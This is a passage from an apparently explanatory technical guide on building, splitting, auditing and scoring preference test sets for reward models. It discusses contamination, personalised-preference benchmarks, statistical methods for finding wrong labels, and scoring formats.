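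Both Skywork models scored higher after retraining on version 0.2, although removing contamination should normally lower a score. The smaller model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs may have reflected different preferences from RewardBench's. That is plausible because another reward model had labelled the Magpie pairs, so the overlap exposed the Skywork models to RewardBench's questions but not its labels. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training.

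The overlap probably didn't put Skywork at the top of the leaderboard, but it could have affected many other entries. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or trained on very similar data.

### The order of operations

Builders can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Group everything that must stay together, including duplicate prompts, all responses to a prompt and all turns of a conversation. If the test is about new people, keep each annotator's work together too.
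2. Split the groups into training and test parts, then remove from training anything that matches the test.
3. Choose filters and their cut-offs using only the training part, and apply the finished filter to the test part without adjusting it.

Splitting the data by annotator can still leave the same prompt in both training and test sets. In about 2% of Community Alignment conversations, users started from a ready-made prompt that other users may also have received. A builder can keep those prompts out of training or report results on them as a separate test.

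Filtering before splitting lets test labels influence the filter. Yeh and Li compared cleaning methods, one of which trains reward models on the dataset and removes the pairs with the lowest margins. If a builder runs this method on the whole dataset, the test pairs help train the models used to decide which test pairs to keep.

Choosing among several training-data filters by their scores on the test part also inflates the result. Suppose a builder tries eight filters, and the resulting reward models all have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best of the eight would be expected to score about 82.5% on 500 test pairs by luck alone. The builder should instead choose the filter using a validation set, a portion of the training part reserved for such decisions.

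*Skywork-Reward-V2* used its human-checked pairs as a validation set for choosing the best version of the reward model, but also to guide the selection and labelling of new training data. Accuracy on those pairs was therefore no longer independent evidence of quality, so it helped that the builders had a separate human-labelled set, which they used to check progress after each round but not to make decisions.

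## Building test sets for individual users

Some test sets measure whether a model can predict one person's choices instead of a population's. In principle, they can include users with opposed preferences, because each label records what a particular user chose. In practice, they are the hardest test sets to build, because one person rarely judges enough pairs to show what they like.

### Few choices and no reasons

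A model often has only 5 to 15 earlier pairs from a user to learn from, according to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a method that uses just three. The pairs also show which response the user chose but not why, a problem that Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. If someone picks the longer, friendlier and better formatted of two training plans, the reason could be any of those qualities or the plan itself.

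With so few pairs, a false explanation can easily fit a user's choices. Suppose a user makes seven choices at random, and a builder checks ten unrelated features, such as length and formality, on which the two responses in every pair differ. There is a 74% chance that a preference for or against at least one feature will match six or more of the choices.

People also change their minds. When the annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of all comparisons. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, independently. Then:

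p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, so p = 0.8

A model that always picked the answer the user usually prefers would still be right only about 80% of the time, or 71% when the preference is slight. Both are rough estimates from a small sample. Users may be even less consistent when both answers are good. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 20 graduate-level students struggled to keep their preferences consistent on complex, high-quality responses.

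### How PersonalRewardBench selects users and pairs

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM users rated several responses at each turn from 1 to 100. The researchers turned these ratings into pairs and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. They then applied three filters:

1. Keep only users with at least five pairs, because anyone with fewer can't supply both a history and a test.
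2. Keep only pairs on which reasonable people could differ. "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" qualifies, but "What is 2+2?" doesn't. A pair also fails if one response is simply wrong.
3. Remove pairs on which five LLM judges all agree. Each judge compared the responses in both orders, which gave ten verdicts per pair.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
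| At least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Judges don't all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

Only 1% of the Chatbot Arena users remain. They came back repeatedly and asked open-ended questions, so they may not resemble typical visitors, many of whom came to test the models.

GPT-4o-mini applied the second filter. The researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and included some in its prompt, which raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. They reserved 50 examples for testing, so the improvement amounts to only a few more correct decisions.

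### Splitting users and their histories

The researchers assigned 40% of users to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing, with a similar mix of frequent and infrequent users in each group. They split the users before applying the last two filters, so the final proportions differ. Chatbot Arena ended up with 23 training, 19 validation and 89 test users, and PRISM with 280, 65 and 378.

They also split each user's conversations by time. The first 50% are used to infer what the user likes, the next 20% to check those inferences, and the last 30% as the target pairs to predict. A user with ten pairs would have five, two and three.

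Splitting a user's conversations by time, and keeping each one whole, avoids the leaks between turns that a random split can cause. It also matches how a personalised system would work, since the system would predict new choices from old ones. But the new choices may concern a different subject, or the user's taste may have changed.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reused these splits and measured how closely each new conversation resembled the user's history. When the resemblance was low, two earlier methods lost 14 and 18 percentage points, while *EpiPersona*'s own method lost about 4. A builder should therefore report results for familiar and unfamiliar topics separately.

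The test users have only 284 target pairs in Chatbot Arena, about three per person, and 3,033 in PRISM, about eight per person. PRISM's pairs also overlap heavily. The median user has 22 pairs from five conversations, and several pairs can come from the same set of responses. Each additional pair in a user's history raised the accuracy of SynthesizeMe, the paper's own method, by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena but by less on PRISM, possibly because of this overlap.

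### The cost of removing what judges agree on

The third filter removes pairs in which one response is nonsense, and it is also meant to catch users who picked the nonsense by accident. But it can remove questions of taste too, such as a discarded prompt that asked for films like the video game *Factorio*.

The paper's main text says the filter keeps pairs on which the judges disagree strongly, but the appendix says it removes pairs on which all five agree and are "100% accurate". The appendix's rule would also keep pairs that all five get wrong.

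The difference could be large. Suppose one of five judges agrees with users on 650 of 1,000 pairs. All five judges agree with the user on 400 of those 1,000 pairs, and all five disagree with the user on another 100. After removing both groups, the judge agrees with users on 250 of the remaining 500 pairs, or 50%. After removing only the 400, it agrees on 250 of 600, or 42%.

Either way, the judge's score falls because the filter removed many of its correct answers. Any model that judges pairs similarly loses points for the same reason. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five filter judges, and Ryan and colleagues also tested it, so its low scores partly reflect how they chose the pairs.

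Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't a filter judge, reached 68.1% on Chatbot Arena with no information about the user. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned it on the public Chatbot Arena data. Another possible reason is that its judgments differ more from the filter judges'. It scored only 56.5% on PRISM.

Disagreement between judges is also weak evidence that a pair concerns personal taste. Judges may disagree because a fact is hard to check or because the responses are equally good. A pair stays in the set if even one judge changes its verdict when the order of the responses changes. The remaining pairs therefore include difficult questions, near-ties and users' mistakes as well as differences in taste. Repeated judgments would help separate these, but a builder working from old logs can't collect them.

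### SynthesizeMe and the results

SynthesizeMe writes a short description of each user, called a persona, and gives it to an LLM judge. It works in three steps:

1. A language model guesses which response the user chose in each earlier pair and explains why. The method keeps explanations that led to correct guesses. It does this ten times with different samples of pairs and keeps the set that best predicts the user's validation pairs.
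2. The model writes a persona from those explanations.
3. The method repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt, to find the earlier choices that work best as examples.

The validation step is a reasonable response to uncertain reasons, but it uses very few pairs. Someone with ten pairs has two for validation. A worthless set of explanations would predict both correctly 25% of the time. With ten such sets, if their predictions were independent, at least one would predict both correctly 94% of the time.

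Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against what PRISM users had said they wanted from a language model. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they found a strong match for 56.1% of the personas generated with Llama 3.3 70B. When they paired personas with random users, the figure was 46% to 47%. The personas therefore contain some information specific to each user, but much of what they describe would fit many people.

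The table shows accuracy for methods based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Told about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Nothing | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| LLM judge | Age, education and other demographics | Not available | 53.9% ± 1.2 |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | Persona and past choices | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.0% ± 1.3 |
| GPO, an earlier personalised method | Past choices | 58.1% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 1.2 |
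| Reward model trained on unfiltered data | Nothing | 71.5% ± 5.1 | 63.5% ± 1.7 |
| The same type of reward model with personas | Persona | 72.2% ± 5.3 | 64.0% ± 1.7 |

Across three sizes of Llama model, all the LLM judges and earlier personalised methods scored between 50% and 62%. SynthesizeMe improved one LLM judge by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.6 on PRISM, so a user's past choices evidently help somewhat. Demographic details didn't help that judge.

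Yet an ordinary reward model that was not given the user's identity did much better. It had trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same two sources, including the test users' earlier choices, and had presumably learned what people on those sites tend to like. Adding personas changed its accuracy by less than a point. A good score on PersonalRewardBench is therefore evidence of personalisation only if the same model does worse without the user's history.

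The Chatbot Arena intervals for LLM judges are probably too narrow. Their width matches 568 independent verdicts, twice the 284 test pairs, which suggests that the researchers counted each pair twice, once in each order. If they had counted each pair once, the margin would be closer to 6 points than 4.

Comparisons between papers are less certain still, even with identical splits. Without user information, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.2% on Chatbot Arena in tests by Zhang and colleagues and 56.7% in the original paper. The prompt or settings may explain the gap, which is larger than the gain from SynthesizeMe for the same judge. EpiPersona, which combines a learned persona with the current conversation, raised that judge's accuracy by about 3 points on PRISM and less than 1 on Chatbot Arena.

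The choice of baseline also matters. The reward-model version of EpiPersona, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 58.5% on PRISM and 57.5% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 57.1% and 54.1% for the non-personalised reward model in the same paper. But Ryan and colleagues had already trained a non-personalised model from the same base on unfiltered data, and it scored 64.3% and 68.3%.

Small gains could mean that the methods are weak or that these users have similar tastes. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found gaps of up to 36% between them when users strongly disagreed. A useful check is to give a method another user's history. If accuracy stays the same, the method hasn't learned anything specific to the user.

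### Writing responses around a user's criteria

The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases its pairs on what users said they needed, which removes the need to guess why a user chose a response. It started with 2,830 users of LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions with each user's earlier posts. Each question comes with about five criteria drawn from the user's stated needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the criteria and another to avoid them, and the first became the chosen response.

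The aim was for both responses to be good and to differ only in how well they suit the user. Human raters scored them from 1 to 5:

| | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| The user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The ranges cover three subject areas. The chosen and rejected responses differ by far the most on the criteria, but the rejected responses are also slightly worse in every other respect. A reward model could use those smaller differences to pick the chosen response without any information about the user.

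Many models did well without information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the responses, scored highest, at 72% to 76%. With the user's criteria in the prompt, it scored 98% to 99%. The labels therefore follow the criteria closely, and the gap of more than 20 points roughly measures how much personal information can help.

Ma and colleagues say the scores are high because users' criteria often overlap with ordinary good advice, such as talking to a supervisor about a problem at work. They also tested for stylistic clues. Simple classifiers given only function words, or measures such as length and punctuation, were right up to 65% of the time. That is well above chance, although the researchers treat it as ruling out a stylistic shortcut. Better evidence against one is that paraphrasing every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

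Giving reward models a user's raw posts usually made them less accurate. Training another model to turn the posts into likely criteria recovered the lost accuracy, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were with no user information. Testing with posts is more realistic than supplying the true criteria, because a deployed system would have to infer them.

The researchers also checked whether each benchmark's ranking of six reward models predicted the quality of the responses those models selected from 16 candidates. The rank correlation was 0.26 for their benchmark and 0.09 for both parts of PersonalRewardBench. With six models, a correlation must be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this comparison can't show which benchmark predicts better.

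### Putting the preference in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) removes the need to infer a preference. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a prompt to suit each response. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

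Each response is right for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the stated preference and always ranked the responses in the same order would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. A model therefore can't raise its score by favoring responses of higher general quality, as it can in Personalized RewardBench.

Each prompt also has two paraphrases. Zhou and Li count a model as consistent if it ranks all four responses in the same order for all three wordings:

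| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

The two models are equally accurate, but small changes in wording affect the second far more. Consistency alone doesn't make a model good, though. Two DPO models were consistent 56% to 59% of the time but had pairwise accuracy of only about 55%, perhaps because the stated preference had little effect on them.

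RMGAP tests whether a reward model follows an explicit request, not whether it can learn what a person likes. Its items are also all synthetic and in English, and people inspected only a fifth of them.

### When to set a preference aside

A known preference doesn't apply in every situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations, rather than pairs of responses. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference, request and four candidate replies, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. One reply follows the preference, two depart from it, one with an acknowledgment and one without, and the fourth answers a different question.

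GPT-5.5 wrote the material and another model checked it. To test whether the preference-following reply could be identified without knowing the user's preference, the researchers showed a third model only the request and the replies, three times. They removed the item if the third model picked the preference-following reply more than once.

The tests covered eight AI assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but no reward models. When the assistants chose among the replies, they handled both situations correctly in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they handled both correctly in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs that could be scored, and in most pairs they followed the preference in both situations.

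In one example, a user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts this advice as a failure, although someone with such a firm preference might agree with it. In a revised sample of 200 pairs, two annotators agreed on 99.25% of their judgments about when preferences apply, but no actual user confirmed the labels.

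A builder could adapt this design for reward models by comparing, in both situations, the scores of a reply that follows the stored preference and one that departs from it. A model that always favoured the reply that follows the preference would get exactly half of these comparisons right.

### Clear labels or real choices

The four test sets differ in how much a real user contributes:

| Test set | Where the preference comes from | What decides the label |
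|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench | A real user's past choices | The user's own choice |
| Personalized RewardBench | A real user's question and stated needs | Written criteria |
| RMGAP | A prompt written by a language model | The response that the prompt was written for |
| PairPref | An invented preference and situation | Whether the preference should apply |

PersonalRewardBench is closest to real users, but its labels don't show why a user made each choice. RMGAP has the clearest signal, because the prompt states the preference and each response wins equally often. Personalized RewardBench lies between them, because its questions and criteria come from real people, but none of those people compared the responses.

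A builder who can recruit participants could combine the strengths of these designs. Participants would first judge ordinary pairs to provide a history, then judge pairs written to differ mainly in one respect, such as length or technical detail. Repeating some pairs a few days later would show how predictable each person is. This would take far more of each person's time than collecting votes from a public website. Ryan and colleagues also note that academic researchers still lack large datasets that follow real users over hundreds of conversations.

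## Auditing a finished test set for wrong labels

Builders rarely revisit labels after releasing a test set, and later test sets often copy those labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten common machine learning test sets were wrong, though correcting them left the models' rankings unchanged. However, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the correction.

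### What random errors do to a score

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a model picks the better response with probability a, whether or not the label is wrong. The model earns a point if it is right and the label is right, or if both are wrong:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. One that is 95% accurate scores 86%, and a perfect model scores 90%. Random errors multiply every gap between models by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels, so a five-point gap shrinks to four points. The expected order of the models stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but a tester needs about 1.6 times as many pairs to detect the smaller gap.

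A tester who knows the fraction of wrong labels, e, can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the score and dividing by 1 − 2e. This works only if the errors are unrelated to which pairs are hard for models and which responses models tend to score highly. Real errors often come from a labelling rule that fails in a particular way, and some models match those errors more often than others, so an auditor has to find the wrong labels to see how they affect a ranking.

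### Item response theory

Designers of exams for people use item response theory to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to look for wrong labels. They ran 114 models, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four test preferences: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (which Land helped to build), RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests of maths and science. They left out 1,822 items, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer, and fitted a curve to each of the rest:

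P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) × σ(k(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's ability;
- b, the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends;
- k, the item's discrimination, or how steeply the curve changes with ability (usually written a);
- c, the floor, which is the probability of a match for a very weak model;
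- d, the ceiling, which is the probability of a match for an arbitrarily strong model.

With a correct label, stronger models should match it more often, so d should be near 1. With a wrong label, they should match it less often, and d should be near 0. The difference is easy to see for a pair with b = 0, k = 2 and c = 0.5:

| | Weak model (θ = −1) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 | 56% | 94% |
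| Ceiling of 0 | 44% | 6% |

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which better models clearly did better, so that wrong labels would distort the estimates less. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. The score for an item is the difference in how well the two curves fit:

suspicion score = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

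The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the curve assigns to a model's response. Suppose two strong models reject the label above, while one of two weak models accepts it and the other rejects it. The average log-likelihood is −0.38 with a ceiling of 0 and −1.76 with a ceiling of 1, so the score, which is the difference, is 1.38. A positive score means the responses look more like responses to a wrong label than to a correct one. Real scores are much smaller (the published examples are all below 0.4) because each fit can also adjust the other three parameters.

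Estimating the ceiling d directly works less well. The estimate was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, so it barely helps rank them, and the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a poor solution. One mislabelled item from RewardBench 2 got a ceiling of 0.73 even though stronger models were clearly less likely to agree with its label.

### How well the method found errors

The method gave 874 items a positive score. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label and classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Among the 200 highest-scoring items, 95% of the labels were wrong, leaving out items that GPT-5.4 called subjective. If subjective items count as successes too, precision was 81% across all 874 items.

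GPT-5.4 also found problems with about 3% of the more than 18,000 items that the method didn't flag. That is roughly 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. Reviewing only the flagged items would therefore miss more than two-fifths of the doubtful labels.

A builder can get most of the benefit without fitting any curves. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. Counting all the models equally gave only 73.5%, because weak models reject many correct labels.

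The method needs a good range of models. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues look for questions on which success correlates poorly with success on other questions, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Human experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed problems in up to 84% of them.

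Preference labels were far more suspect than answer keys:

| Benchmark | Items fitted | Flagged | Part with the highest share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 (7%) | Chat, hard (32%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 (10%) | Precise instructions (21%) |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 (4%) | Chat (13%) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 (9%) | Knowledge (14%) |
| Three multiple-choice tests | 6,322 | 32 (0.5%) | GPQA Diamond (4%) |

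### Three causes of wrong labels

Land and Bikel read every item outside GPQA Diamond that scored above 0.05 and found three recurring causes. The most common was a construction rule that doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is better. In the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, the chosen response is a short summary and the rejected one is long and contains a planted error. One prompt asks for a program to find the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected one contains working code. A reward model that prefers the code loses a point, which the benchmark counts as a bias toward style.

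Labels based on a model's ratings can also be wrong. In one RewardBench pair, GPT-4 rated a long list of Japanese business customs above a short one, and that rating set the label. But the long list includes the claim that women are expected to lead meetings, which is the reverse of the usual practice.

Builders also inherited errors from older datasets. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The reference answer is 150, but the correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version. JudgeBench includes a question about the path of an object dropped by a hawk, for which the original source gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres. An intermediate benchmark changed the answer to 198.7 when it added more options, and JudgeBench copied the changed answer.

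The third cause was that no single answer was best. One RewardBench pair compares two slogans for an environmental charity, "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" and a more poetic one. Such pairs were more common lower in the ranking, which explains much of the fall in precision.

The strongest evidence of error came from 27 items that the method couldn't score because every generative model rejected the label. Land and Bikel inspected these items by hand and judged 22 of the labels wrong and five subjective.

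### A reward model that matched the wrong labels

A model that is good at recognising better responses should usually disagree with a wrong label. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The other reward models behaved much like ordinary language models, so this high agreement isn't typical of reward models. The gap didn't appear on the multiple-choice tests.

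Land and Bikel suggest two possible explanations. One is accidental contamination, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* drew on 40 million public preference pairs, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. The other is over-optimisation, in which developers create training data or choose between versions of a model with the benchmarks in mind. Skywork hasn't released the training data for these models, so outsiders can't check for overlap. Land and Bikel also note that a model may share a benchmark's labelling patterns for other reasons.

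New pairs built by the same rules would help distinguish between these explanations. If the model also preferred useless one-line summaries in new RM-Bench-style pairs, it would have learned the rule. If it matched the wrong labels only on the published pairs, memorisation would be more likely.

Whatever the cause, this kind of agreement can hide a large difference in quality. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, 100 of them with wrong labels. Model A is right on 95% of the sound pairs and matches 38% of the wrong labels. Model B is right on 90% of the sound pairs and matches 78% of the wrong labels:

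| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from 900 sound labels | 855 | 810 |
| Points from 100 wrong labels | 38 | 78 |
| Reported accuracy | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy with all labels corrected | 91.7% | 83.2% |

The wrong labels shrink an 8.5-point gap to half a point. If more than about 11% of the labels were wrong, B would come first. Random errors can't reverse the ranking like this, since they affect both models in the same way.

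### Using neighbouring examples to find contradictions

Item response theory needs answers from many models. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, instead look for labels that clash with those of similar prompts, using one language model to find them. They audited HH-RLHF in these steps:

1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Show the language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation and both responses, and record the probability it gives to the labelled choice.
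3. Repeat this 15 times, each time adding one neighbouring pair and its label as an example, and measure the change in the logarithm of the probability.
4. Average the 15 changes and compare the result with those of the neighbours.
5. Flag the pairs with the most extreme results in either direction.

If the probability of the labelled choice is 0.6 without an example and 0.2 with one, the change in log probability is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.1. A large negative average means the label looks plausible on its own but conflicts with how people labelled similar prompts. A large positive average usually means the model gave the label a very low probability without examples and only a somewhat higher one with them.

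The name comes from the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a group, averaged over all possible groups. Fifteen neighbours form 32,768 possible groups, so Song and colleagues measure only what each neighbour adds alone. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with estimates based on larger groups.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and decided whether either label was wrong. In one flagged pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether they can drive. The chosen response suggests that they try driving first to see if it is safe, and the rejected one suggests a bus or a taxi. In the neighbouring pair, a user wants to cheat their way out of a drunk-driving charge, and the label favours the refusal. The flagged pair's label is clearly wrong by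 ordinary safety standards.

In the test split, Song and colleagues flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors, some of them in neighbours of the flagged pairs. Of the flagged pairs, 31.5% had wrong labels, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. The method therefore saves reviewers some work but misses most of the errors. If 18.4% of the whole split is wrong by Gemini's standard, the split contains about 1,570 errors, roughly eight times as many as the audit confirmed.

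That standard is open to question because Bai and colleagues largely let their annotators decide what "helpful" meant, while Song and colleagues told Gemini to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Some of the 191 labels may count as errors only under a rule the annotators were not given.

### How far the arbitrators agreed

Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the flagged test pairs and their neighbours. Any two of the three models gave the same verdict on 60% to 68% of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. At those rates, two models would agree by chance on 53% to 57% of the comparisons, so Cohen's kappa is at most about 0.3.

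At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Changing only those 38 labels is safer, but it leaves errors that only one or two models recognised.

Three other models, asked which response they preferred, disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the 191 labels Gemini judged wrong and on 87% to 95% of the 38 unanimous ones, compared with only 35% to 39% across the full test split. But they also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, which weakens their support for Gemini's judgments. Nobody collected new human judgments, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the arbitrators and the tested models may share the same assumptions.

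### A small gain from retraining

To find out whether corrections help in training, Song and colleagues ran the same audit on the training split and trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of it. The repaired test set in the last column leaves out 49 pairs in which Gemini rejected both labels, and reverses 142 other labels:

| Training data | Pairs | Original test set | Repaired test set |
|---|---|---|---|
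| Unchanged | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors removed | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| All flagged pairs removed | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Reversible errors swapped, the rest removed | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% |

The best gain is about half a percentage point, and it is uncertain. Another run on the swapped data, with an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55% on the original test set, barely above the unchanged data. When the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint, with five runs each on the swapped and unchanged data, swapping raised average accuracy on the repaired test set by 0.15 points.

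The gain was larger on the 142 reversed test labels. Accuracy there, averaged over the five runs, rose from 68.3% to 71.9%, or about five pairs. But Gemini had decided which labels to reverse in both the training and test sets, so part of the improvement may come from the reward model learning Gemini's standard.

### Strong models as auditors

Both audits rely on strong language models to find suspect labels and to confirm them. If the models share a false belief, they will flag a correct label and then confirm that the label is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different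 companies had built them. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Removing one model from the process doesn't solve this. Land and Bikel repeated their analysis without GPT-5.4's own answers and got almost the same ranking, but the remaining 113 models may have the same blind spots.

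A very hard question can also produce the same curve as a wrong label, because weaker models guess while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong answer. The method flagged six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, which experts write and other experts check, and Land and Bikel treat all six as false alarms. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers as the key. This overrated models weaker than that one, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and underrated stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. An audit by today's models could therefore overturn a correct label that only a better model or an expert would recognise as correct.

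A strong model may fail an item because the item is hard or because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which audits image-recognition tests, reports that keeping the items models get wrong raises the share of label errors in a test set. It cites earlier work that found about half of the top models' remaining mistakes on ImageNet weren't real mistakes.

Even perfect human reviewers can't remove the bias if they see only the labels that a model rejects. In the earlier example, model A rejects 62 of the 100 wrong labels. If the reviewers correct those 62 and never see the other 38, A's score rises to (855 + 62 + 38) / 1,000, or 95.5%, although its true accuracy is 91.7%. The audit has replaced an underestimate with a larger overestimate. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the labels that strong models accept, without knowing which response the label or the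 models favour.

### Repairing, removing or marking an item

Once reviewers confirm a problem, the builder has to decide what to do with the item. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept 668 of the 2,500 very difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

The researchers allowed a repair only if it preserved what the question was meant to test. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose between or combined them, changing as little as possible. Repairs were limited to subjects where others could check the answer, such as maths and chemistry. Each uncertain question comes with the reason for the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

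The same approach suits preference pairs, although many of them can be repaired just by swapping the two responses:

| Problem | Action | Example from Land and Bikel |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected response is clearly better by the stated criteria | Swap the responses | The prompt asks for code that rounds to the nearest integer, and the chosen code rounds down |
| Both responses are wrong | Write a correct response or remove the pair | Two wrong fractions for a repeating decimal |
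| The criteria don't separate the responses | Remove the pair or count it as a tie | Two reasonable slogans for a charity |
| Qualified reviewers disagree, or none are available | Mark the pair as uncertain and report it separately | The disputed GPQA questions |

Disagreement from strong models is a reason to review a label, but not enough to justify changing it. As with filtering, swapping a label is riskier than removing the pair.

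A builder should trace each error to its source before fixing it. RM-Bench makes several pairs from each prompt, and one misread fraction caused four of them to be mislabeled. Correcting only the pair an audit flagged would leave the other three mislabeled.

Scores from before and after a correction also can't be compared directly. The same eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on HLE-Verified than on the original exam. A builder who corrects a test set should give it a new version number, publish a list of the changes and rerun earlier models, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the corrections for an improvement in the models.

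## Scoring models and reporting the result

After settling the labels, the builder needs a rule for turning a model's scores into a result. That rule determines the result that guessing would get and how much each mistake counts, and it can change which model ranks first.

### Formats and chance levels

| Format | What the result measures | Result for random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | How often the chosen response scores higher | 50% |
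| One right response among four | How often it scores above all three others | 25% |
| Full ranking | Pairs in the right order minus pairs in the wrong order, divided by all pairs (Kendall's tau) | 0 |
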